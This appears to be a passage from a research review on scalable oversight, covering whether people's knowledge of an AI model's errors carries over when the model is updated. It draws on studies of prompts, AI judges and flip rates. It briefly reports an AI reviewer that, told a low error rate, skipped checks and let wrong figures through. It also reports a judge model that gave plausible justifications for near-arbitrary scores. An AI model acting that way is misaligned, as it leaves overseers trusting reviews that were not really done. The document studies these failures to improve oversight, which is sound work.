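Even untrained people were much better at spotting GPT-5's faces than StyleGAN2's, probably because GPT-5's faces look obviously too polished. A successor's faces can therefore be easier to catch even when the old cues no longer work. People also retained what they had learned. When 342 of them returned five months later, their accuracy on the generator they knew had not fallen significantly.

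Some people's skill at spotting AI-generated faces appears not to depend on which model made them. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Without training, these super-recognisers identified 41% of StyleGAN3 faces as AI-generated, compared with about 30% for other people. Earlier research had found that super-recognisers were also better on StyleGAN2. About five minutes of training on visible flaws helped both groups by a similar amount, so Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers use cues unrelated to those flaws. Their advantage held across both generators, but it is more a talent than a skill learned by watching a model.

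### Old prompts on a new image model

People who work with a model also learn how to instruct it, and this skill is easier to study because researchers can save and reuse the instructions. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing prompts, with at least ten tries each. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without their knowledge. Software scored how similar each result was to the target.

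DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. If Q(p, m) is the average score when prompts written for model p run on model m, the whole gain splits into two parts:

Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(2, 3) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 3)].

Running the old prompts on the new model, Q(2, 3) − Q(2, 2), added 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. Replacing the old prompts with ones that people had written for DALL-E 3, Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 3), added another 0.0079, or 48%. (The percentages fall short of 100 because of rounding.)

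The old prompts worked better on the new model than on the old one, which supports the optimistic view. But a person who kept using them unchanged would have done worse than people who had started on DALL-E 3 that day, which is negative transfer by the strict definition. The newcomers' prompts were 24% longer on average and suited DALL-E 3 in particular, which could make use of more detail. They brought no significant improvement when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2.

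Adapting seems to have been easy. People learned by trial and error what DALL-E 3 could do, in a session that typically took 22 minutes, and the researchers found no clear sign that skilled users benefited more from adapting than unskilled ones. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts was a poor substitute, removing 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. An experienced DALL-E 2 user would presumably have adapted too, but nobody in the experiment moved from one model to the other. Finding out whether experience speeds up or slows down adaptation would require records that follow the same people through a change of model, such as chat logs. The participants could also see at once how well a prompt had worked because they had the target image in front of them, whereas overseers rarely have the right answer to compare with the model's.

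### Recognising a style and catching a mistake

Russell and colleagues asked experts to judge whether an AI wrote an article. An overseer already knows that an AI produced the output and needs to judge whether it is wrong. The researchers did not investigate factual accuracy, so their results cannot show that the experts would have caught false statements.

A cue can reliably identify AI-written text without helping an overseer find errors in it. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 AI outputs, 10 of them wrong, and the word "testament" appears in 60% of both the right and the wrong ones. If human writers never used the word, its presence would prove AI authorship. But an overseer who flagged every output containing it would catch 6 of the 10 errors and raise 54 false alarms. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 60%, so d′ is zero. A cue, including the hedging that marks a text as GPT's,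 helps an overseer find errors only if it is more common in wrong outputs than in right ones.

Some cues serve both purposes. The experts often flagged quotations that sounded invented, and an invented quotation in a news article is a mistake whoever wrote it. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini models make up named sources and quotations in news articles, so an overseer who had learned to check these in one Gemini model would have good reason to check them in the next. The face studies are closer to error-spotting than the text studies because a cue such as a third front tooth is a mistake by the generator. But whether a lab's models keep making the same mistakes is a separate question from whether they keep the same writing style.

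*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) measured the two skills separately by having participants rate news fragments on one scale from machine to human and on another from fake to legitimate. People who said they were familiar with fake news did somewhat better on both scales, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.29, which suggests that the skills overlap. Participants as a whole could not tell machine text from human text, but this is compatible with the experts' success because most people are probably more like the nonexperts. Still, the study deserves little weight. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, leaving very few human ones for comparison. The published figures also conflict. If 1,054 participants each rated at least five fragments, they would have made more than 5,000 judgments, but the study reports 2,318.

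People also acquire the two skills differently. The experts learned to recognise AI writing by working with a lot of it, without anyone marking their answers. Even for this skill, experience without feedback can mislead. Milička and colleagues had 254 Czech speakers pick out GPT-4o's text from pairs of passages. Those who learned the right answer after each pair improved, while those who didn't made the most errors when they felt most confident. To learn where a model makes mistakes, an overseer needs feedback on its outputs. That feedback often comes as late as it did for the doctor predicting readmissions, and it may not come at all. An overseer can therefore work with a model for years and recognise its prose at once, yet have little knowledge of its errors to carry over to its successor.

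## The case for oversight that does not depend on knowing one model

Someone who knows nothing about a model's habits can still catch its errors by checking the output. A programmer runs the tests, an accountant redoes the sum, and an editor phones the person quoted. None of them needs to remember how an earlier model behaved. On this view, an update that moves the error boundary does little harm where good checks exist.

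*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the fullest case for this kind of oversight, although it is about explanations, not updates. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them check whether the answer is correct. Suppose software reports whether a maze has a way through. A person who gets only a "yes" must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the software also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds.

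Another of their examples involves Avery, who classifies images correctly 80% of the time. An AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let Avery recognise every right answer. Avery accepts those and classifies the rest alone, so together they get 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right. If a successor is right 60% of the time and its answers are as easy to verify, Avery and the successor get 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 92% right from the first day. Where the new errors fall doesn't matter, as long as Avery is no worse on those images than on others. The trained Marvin worker, by contrast, could lose almost all her earnings when Marvin improved.

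Fok and Weld also compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is consistent, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification.

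One of the five successes, an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, is also open to another reading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed its data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise took the AI's word for it, which isn't verification. (This does not explain the gain that the experiment also found on questions about long texts.)

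### What a check costs

Checking takes time, and an overseer may reasonably skip it when errors are rare or do little harm. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes people as weighing the effort of engaging with a task, or of verifying the AI's answer, against the benefit.

Suppose a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes ten hours to fix. Checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The overseer should therefore check a model that errs on 10% of outputs, because skipping the check would lose an average of 60 minutes, but not one that errs on 2%, where skipping would lose only 12.

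These figures come from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, who also worked out how long to spend when a partial check is possible. Let q be the model's error rate, κ the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it and c the cost of missing it. If the chance of overlooking an error decays exponentially as checking goes on, the overseer who loses least time overall checks for

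V = κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R),

and does not check at all when q is below q†. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, q† is about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to overseers who are right or wrong about the error rate.

| Error rate the overseer believes | True error rate | Minutes of checking | Outputs with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
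| 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 2% | 12.3 | 0.17% |
| 2% | 10% | 4.3 | 4.2% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The first two rows support the view that knowledge of a particular model matters little. If an overseer is right about the error rate, the share of outputs that still contain an error when they leave her is the same for a bad model as for a fairly good one, and a better successor just saves her time. But if she believes the rate is 2% when it is 10%, she loses about 12 minutes per output, counting the extra errors as lost time, compared with about four for the opposite mistake.

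So an overseer who checks the work directly still has to know how reliable the model is on each kind of work, but nothing else about it. An update can change that reliability, as it did for the doctor predicting readmissions, whose software became less reliable on elderly patients.

An overseer has to check many outputs to justify no longer checking. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked outputs with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. After an update, those results come from a model that is no longer in use.

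Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written briefs containing nine financial figures each. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it missed no errors. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure whose source it looked up, so it could still catch errors but checked too few figures. Warning it that nobody had verified the 3% hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people, but the formula predicts the same result for anyone who weighs costs this way.

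### Work that nobody can check in full

An overseer with a 40-hour week and 27-minute checks can check 89 outputs. If she receives 1,000, she has to choose. A random 89 will contain about 9% of the errors. If she knows that half the errors fall in one group of 89 outputs, she can catch half of them. An update that moves those errors elsewhere could leave her catching almost none, although each check is as good as before. (A model's stated confidence might tell her where to look instead, if it is a reliable sign.)

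*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes why people reviewing AI-written code may skim it. Human judgement is in limited supply, and when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, skimming becomes rational even for a reviewer who means to be careful. The amount of code that people review therefore doesn't show how closely they read it.

Splitting a task into parts sometimes helps when the task is hard because of its length. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break up the questions it was least confident about and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 on factual research. It did not rise on spotting deception, presumably because the parts concerned what a conversation was about and not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

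Other work is hard to check no matter how much time people have. In a variation of Fok and Weld's maze, the question is which of three exits is nearest. A path to one exit then proves very little, and they expect people to need the shortest paths to all three. When a court needs a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, nobody can verify it yet. Checks that depend on reading a model's reasoning also fail if a successor stops writing it out.

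In such cases, Fok and Weld recommend following whichever is more likely to be right, the human or the AI. Their theory therefore still requires knowledge of the particular machine when people cannot verify its output. They give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. A photographer who buys a new camera may have to learn its error boundary again.

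### People checking answers outside their field

An overseer may also know too little about the subject to check a model's answers. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on three of the four each person saw, and they told participants that the model was right most of the time.

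People working alone had an accuracy of 0.55, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With GPT-3.5's help, their accuracy was 0.71, still below the model's own 0.75, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. They moved less towards its answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but the odds they assigned to a wrong answer still roughly doubled.

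Questioning the model helped some of them. Each of the 192 people faced one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 ended up with the right answer to it. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. Catching contradictions looks like a general skill, but the researchers doubt that it would work on a model whose mistakes were consistent.

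Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half and did better when it was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions in much the same fields, again with 75% of them right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 0.73 or 0.74, depending on whether they also had research questions suggested by GPT-4. Ten people who did the same research without help from an AI scored 0.73, and two of them scored higher than all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. Seeing the AI's answer first seems to have led people to look for evidence that supported it.

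These people were not specialists, and verification in Fok and Weld's sense requires enough knowledge to recognise a right answer. A surgeon would presumably have checked the surgery questions better. The results therefore apply most to overseers who were not trained in the work their model has begun to do, which becomes more likely as successors take on harder jobs.

### AI judges as a second opinion

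If the overseer can't check an output, perhaps another AI can. Developers already use AI judges, which are models that score or compare other models' outputs. Unfortunately, they may be weak where people most need them, on work that no test covers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as a coin toss, despite leading general tests of AI agents. (Each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.)

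A second opinion also adds little if it repeats the mistakes of the first. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by running the same AI judge several times and taking the majority vote. Predictions that treated the votes as independent missed the juries' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 9.3 on another. Predictions that accounted for how often the votes were wrong together missed by 0.8 and 0.4. Juries of different models also did worse than independent votes would have.

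Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate, either. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model, and found no significant gain in accuracy from any release to the next.

### When the judge itself changes version

An overseer who relies on an AI judge has to learn what its scores mean, but developers update these judges. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three such updates by having the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals, drawn from a pool of 348 whose flaws human reviewers had verified. They collected 14,882 judge responses, including those from a later check on two pairs of commercial models, and fixed the analysis for each stage before collecting its scores.

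They wanted to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter. The table shows the average shift in scores, measured in standard deviations (SD), and how much of the top 30% of proposals changed with the judge. Scores also vary when the same version marks a proposal twice, so the last column gives the turnover beyond what that variation produces.

| Change of judge | Average shift | Top 30% that changed | Change beyond rerun variation |
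|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Three updates are too few to show whether newer judges are usually stricter, but they refute the idea that newer judges always are. Mistral's 59% turnover is the most striking figure, though Gemma's update added more turnover beyond what reruns would produce. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, which made much of its top 30% arbitrary. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones. An overseer who read the justifications without comparing the scores could easily have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version still distinguished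 good work from bad on code review.

An obvious repair is to recalibrate, for example by adding half a point to every score from a judge that has become stricter. To explain why this often fails, Zhang and Yang write a judge's score for proposal x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of x on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is the judge's general leniency, and g converts the total into a mark on the scale. If only b changes, the proposals keep their order and recalibration works. If w changes, the order of some proposals changes too. Two proposals that both scored 6 under the old judge might now score 4 and 8, and no rule that converts a 6 into a single new number can be right for both. If g flattens, as it did with Mistral, almost every proposal gets the same mark, and recalibration cannot recover the differences between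 them.

Gemma's ordering of the proposals changed, but this was not visible in its average. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest, and the two shifts largely cancelled out. For Qwen, a conversion rule fitted to at least 40 proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. But for both models, even a rule fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. Giving both versions the same background facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap, so differences in the two versions' knowledge probably don't explain it.

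Zhang and Yang propose testing each new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals before relying on it. The test shows whether to recalibrate, rescore everything or reject the new version. They set its thresholds after seeing some of the data, but applied them unchanged to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which had made the judge stricter. The result indicated recalibration, which reduced disagreement between the two versions on pass/fail decisions from 33% to 19%. The test requires proposals whose quality people have already established, so an organisation that replaced its specialists with an AI judge would still need specialists to build the test set and to extend it when the work changed.

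## How far a successor's errors move

In the Marvin game, the harm an update did depended on which cases the successor got wrong. Researchers can identify these errors by giving both models the same cases and comparing their answers. This doesn't require overseers, so there is far more evidence about how errors change between models than about the overseers themselves.

### Counting the errors that move

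Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and its successor gets 850 right, but 60 of the successor's 150 errors are negative flips, meaning cases the old model got right.

| | Successor right | Successor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The successor corrected 110 of the old model's errors and made 60 new ones, for a net gain of 50 correct cases. The compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct cases that the successor also gets right, is 740/800, or 92.5%. Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Some divide the new errors by the old model's correct cases, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%, and equals one minus the compatibility score. Others divide them by all cases, which gives 6%.

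The choice of denominator matters a lot when the old model was weak. *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), divides by all cases. On a set of school maths problems, Microsoft's small model Phi 1 got 3.41% right and Phi 1.5 got 30.02% right. The flip rate was 2.01% of all problems, but Phi 1.5 failed on 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

Neither rate directly shows whether knowledge of the old model is still useful. An overseer might know exactly which 200 cases the old model got wrong and check only those. She would have caught all of the old model's errors, but would catch 90 of the successor's 150, or 60%. A newcomer who checked 200 cases at random would catch about 30. The share of errors the overseer catches has fallen by 40 percentage points but is still three times the newcomer's.

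Her knowledge of the old model's errors becomes a handicap only if the successor errs more often on the cases the old model got right than on those it got wrong, that is, if the compatibility score is lower than the successor's accuracy. In the example, the score is well above the accuracy (92.5% against 85%), but in the worst case calculated for the Marvin game it was below (81% against 85%). Real overseers know the kinds of cases the old model gets wrong but don't have a list of them, so their knowledge would help them less than it helps this imaginary overseer.

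### Simulated updates and early language models

Besides the Marvin experiment, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* describes simulated updates on three sets of real records. The models predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether borrowers were a credit risk and whether patients would die in hospital. The updated models performed better, but they made errors on 24% to 60% of the cases the old models had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40).

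At the lowest score, the successor kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. Such a successor can be more accurate overall only if the old model was right on at most 62.5% of cases. If the successor was right on more than 40% of all cases, as any useful yes-or-no predictor would be, its errors fell disproportionately on cases the old model had gotten right. An overseer's knowledge of the old model does harm in that situation. However, these models made predictions from tables of records, and language models have generally done better.

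Echterhoff and colleagues were among the first to measure how often updating a language model turns right answers into wrong ones. For four updates of small open models, they gave the old and new versions the same extra training for each task and compared the results. More answers flipped from right to wrong where the gain in accuracy was small. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, Llama 2 scored only 0.2 points higher than Llama 1, and 10.3% of all answers flipped from right to wrong. Phi 2 scored 8.3 points higher than Phi 1.5, and 3.1% flipped.

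This is partly arithmetic, since a successor that makes few errors cannot make many new ones. It is still a problem for overseers, because they have little reason to suspect that the errors have changed when an update barely changes the average, yet about 38% of Llama 2's errors on HellaSwag were new. The pattern also depends on how flips are measured. On the school maths problems, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 brought the largest gain and the fewest flips as a share of all cases, but the most flips as a share of the cases the old model got right.

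A flip is harder to define for tasks without a single right answer. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of conversations by how many words they shared with a reference summary. Llama 2's average score was slightly higher than Llama 1's, but 49% of its summaries scored lower than Llama 1's for the same conversations. That figure includes any drop, however small, so it doesn't mean that half the summaries went wrong.

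### Five updates on six tests

Sheng and Lu (2026) report a fuller set of measurements in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied five updates within the same family of models, plus the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3. All the models were open and had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K and MATH (school and competition maths), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs, which the researchers graded by running tests). The table shows the percentage of the old model's correct answers that the successor got wrong.

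| Test | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH | 5.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 |
| MBPP | 13.5 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 11.7 | 12.9 |

Every update produced flips on every test, although average accuracy fell in only one of the 30 comparisons (Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, by 0.6 points). On multiple-choice tests, larger accuracy gains did not protect against flips. Gemma 2 gained 14.2 points on MMLU-Pro but still lost a quarter of the old model's correct answers. Mistral had the highest flip rate in the table, 55.2%, but its old model had solved only 449 of the competition problems.

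The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss, because the old models were often guessing. Mistral 0.2 got 27.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and most of them offer ten options. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, about 29% of its correct answers were luck. A successor that guessed again at random would get nine in ten of these wrong, which alone would produce a flip rate of about 26%, close to the 28.3% that Sheng and Lu measured. For Qwen 2.5, which got 41.5% right, luck would account for about half of the flips. The true effect of luck is likely to be smaller, since two versions with similar training may well make the same guess. An overseer could never have learned which guesses would be lucky, so these flips don't make her knowledge obsolete.

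A program rarely passes its tests by luck, so the code results are more informative. They are also less precise, because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval.

Many of a successor's errors can be new to an overseer even when the flip rate is low. Qwen 3 failed on only 2.6% of the GSM8K problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved. But Qwen 2.5 had solved about nine in ten, so these 31 failures made up 38% of Qwen 3's roughly 82 errors. As models improve, fewer problems remain that both a model and its successor could get wrong, so a growing share of the successor's errors may be new.

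Still, Qwen 3 failed on about 41% of the problems that Qwen 2.5 had got wrong, compared with 2.6% of the others, so someone who knew where Qwen 2.5 failed would have had an excellent idea of where to look for Qwen 3's errors. For Llama 2, the same calculation on the HellaSwag results gives 62% and 14%. Many errors moved in both updates, but the old errors still predicted the new ones much better than chance.

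These calculations treat each question separately, which makes the case for carry-over look stronger than it is. The models answered exactly the same questions, whereas an overseer mostly sees new cases and has to generalise from old ones. The persistence of errors helps her only if those errors have something in common that she can recognise.

### Telling real flips from random variation

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, so an apparent flip may mean nothing. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. He gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each model ten times and calculated, for each question,

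RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions and S is the typical error in that difference. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change.

By this standard, 21% of questions changed reliably between Llama 3 and 3.1, and 28% between Qwen 2.5 and 3. The newer model did reliably worse on 10.3% of all questions in the Llama update and 12.7% in the Qwen update. For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared the results with a single run of each model. Of the 329 changes in the single runs, 83 were noise, and the single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes. Most flips in single-run studies are therefore probably real, but such studies miss many changes in how often a model is right.

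The threshold for a reliable change was low. For Llama, a difference of two answers in ten was enough, and on a question that both versions get right half the time, chance alone produces a difference at least that large in about half of comparisons. But the median change was much larger, at five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

Cacioli also reports that Qwen's 254 deteriorations did not exceed chance, because they fell below the cut-off of 299 obtained by shuffling the version labels. This test appears to show that deteriorations did not outnumber improvements, not that they were noise. Swapping the labels on a question that really changed reverses the direction of the change but does not remove it. Qwen had 560 reliable changes in all, and if each were equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration, the cut-off would also be 299.

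The changes followed some patterns by subject that an overseer could have noticed. Llama 3.1 got better at economics, law and psychology questions and worse at physics, while Qwen 3 got better at physics and worse at law. A person who had learned to trust Llama 3 on physics would have been in the same position as the doctor whose software became less reliable on elderly patients. Experience with one family's update would not have helped much with the other's, because the correlation between the two families' changes on individual questions was only 0.11.

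### Changes in recent commercial models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a stricter test on much stronger models. They gave 900 items to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each. They counted an item as reliably changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the model's chance of success had moved by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the individual answers between versions, almost no items counted as changed, so chance does not plausibly explain the results below.

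| Upgrade | Test | Average change (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Olympiad maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
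| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

So when strong commercial models are updated, some errors still disappear while new ones appear. The shares of items that changed are likely higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were inconsistent. On several widely used tests, far fewer items could change.

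The olympiad results show that errors can also move back. Fifteen per cent of the problems got reliably worse from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 5% did from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Some of what Sol lost was therefore ground that GPT-5.5 had only just gained. An overseer who went straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol would have found the model more familiar than one who had adjusted to GPT-5.5 in between. (With only 100 problems, the exact percentages are uncertain.)

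Some of the new errors may also be trivial. When Xu and Wu ignored small departures from the required format, Sol's 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points. Such formatting errors matter when software has to read the output, but a human overseer might not count them as errors.

### How the kind of change matters

Minor adjustments seem to move fewer errors than replacements do. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) took a keyword search that finds documents for a model to read and replaced it with each of three neural searches, which match texts by learned features. On 3,452 questions, the keyword search found a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600. The best replacement did so for 2,959 but failed on 63 of the original 1,600, and the other two failed on 89 and 97. When only a setting of the keyword search was adjusted, it failed on 20 or 23. The losses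 were much larger if only the top result counted, at 8.6% to 37.5% of the old successes across three sets of questions.

A successor's errors also depend on the instructions its users give it. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models judge how relevant a passage was to a search query, using two fixed sets of instructions. On one collection of queries, exact agreement with human judges under the simpler instructions fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 mini, so the successor must have misjudged at least 36% of the passages the old model had judged correctly. Under the more elaborate instructions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Two overseers in the same organisation could therefore see opposite changes in accuracy after the same update if their teams instruct the model differently.

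### Whether old weak spots point to new errors

Beyond knowing the old model's past failures, an overseer may have a sense of where it was unreliable, even when it happened to be right. If new errors tend to appear in those places, her knowledge would help with negative flips as well as with the errors that persist.

Sheng and Lu tested something close to this. They took the cases each old model had got right and checked whether those that later flipped to wrong were the ones it had been least confident about. For multiple choice, they defined confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. For maths and code, they used the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote. They scored the prediction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip had lower confidence than a randomly chosen case that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

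| Test | Lowest and highest score across the five updates |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74–0.84 |
| GPQA | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.54–0.68 |
| MATH | 0.55–0.70 |
| HumanEval | 0.44–0.64 |
| MBPP | 0.48–0.70 |

Low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple choice, less well on maths and poorly on code, especially HumanEval. An overseer who checked a fifth of the cases the old model used to get right, starting with the least confident, would find about 46% of the flips with a score of 0.81 (Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro). With a score of 0.55 (Llama 3.1 on HumanEval), she would find about 24%, hardly more than the 20% she would find by checking at random. These estimates assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for flips and for other cases.

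The multiple-choice result suggests that many new errors appear near the limit of what the old model could do. An overseer who checks widely around the old model's known weak spots, not just the exact cases it failed, might then catch many new errors too. In code, checking more widely would apparently help little.

But the study tested models' confidence, not people's knowledge. An overseer normally can't see these probabilities, and since the analysis included only cases the old model got right, she would have seen it succeed in such cases. Lucky guesses alone could also produce much of the pattern on multiple choice, though little of it on code, because they are low-confidence answers that a successor is likely to get wrong.

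The update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is a reason not to assume that the pattern is general. The score on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, meaning that flips tended to occur where Llama 2 had been more confident. An overseer who had checked those answers less closely would have faced a disproportionate share of the new errors. Sheng and Lu treat this update as a special case because Llama 3 was so much stronger and Llama 2 had got few answers right.

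### The successor's own confidence

The overseer might instead look at the successor's confidence. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence identified flips well among the cases the old model had got right, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85. But an overseer can't tell which cases those are without the correct answers. When Sheng and Lu included all cases, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

This drop matters less to an overseer who wants to catch all of the successor's errors, old or new. Most of the successor's errors on MMLU-Pro were ones the old model had also made, and the successor presumably has low confidence in many of those answers too. The test counts flags on these shared errors as false alarms because the errors are not new, but this overseer would still want them flagged. The lower score is a real problem for someone who has to find the new errors in particular, for instance to decide which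 cases to send back to the old model. On GSM8K, where the two old Qwen models had got most problems right, the scores for their updates barely changed (from 0.76 to 0.74 and from 0.78 to 0.76).

Comparing the two versions' outputs sometimes worked better than using the successor's confidence, mostly on code and harder maths. No single signal in the paper was best for every task and update.

Some evidence suggests that knowing when to trust a model's confidence carries over within a family. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well the confidence of 33 models separated their right answers from their wrong ones in different subjects. The pattern across subjects had an average correlation of 0.41 between models of the same family and 0.09 between models of different families. These figures are rough because the measurements for individual models were not very reliable. An improvement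 can also be misleading. Confidence became a better guide from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 mainly because the newer model no longer made some of the confident errors, not because it was less confident in the errors that remained.

### Errors that models share

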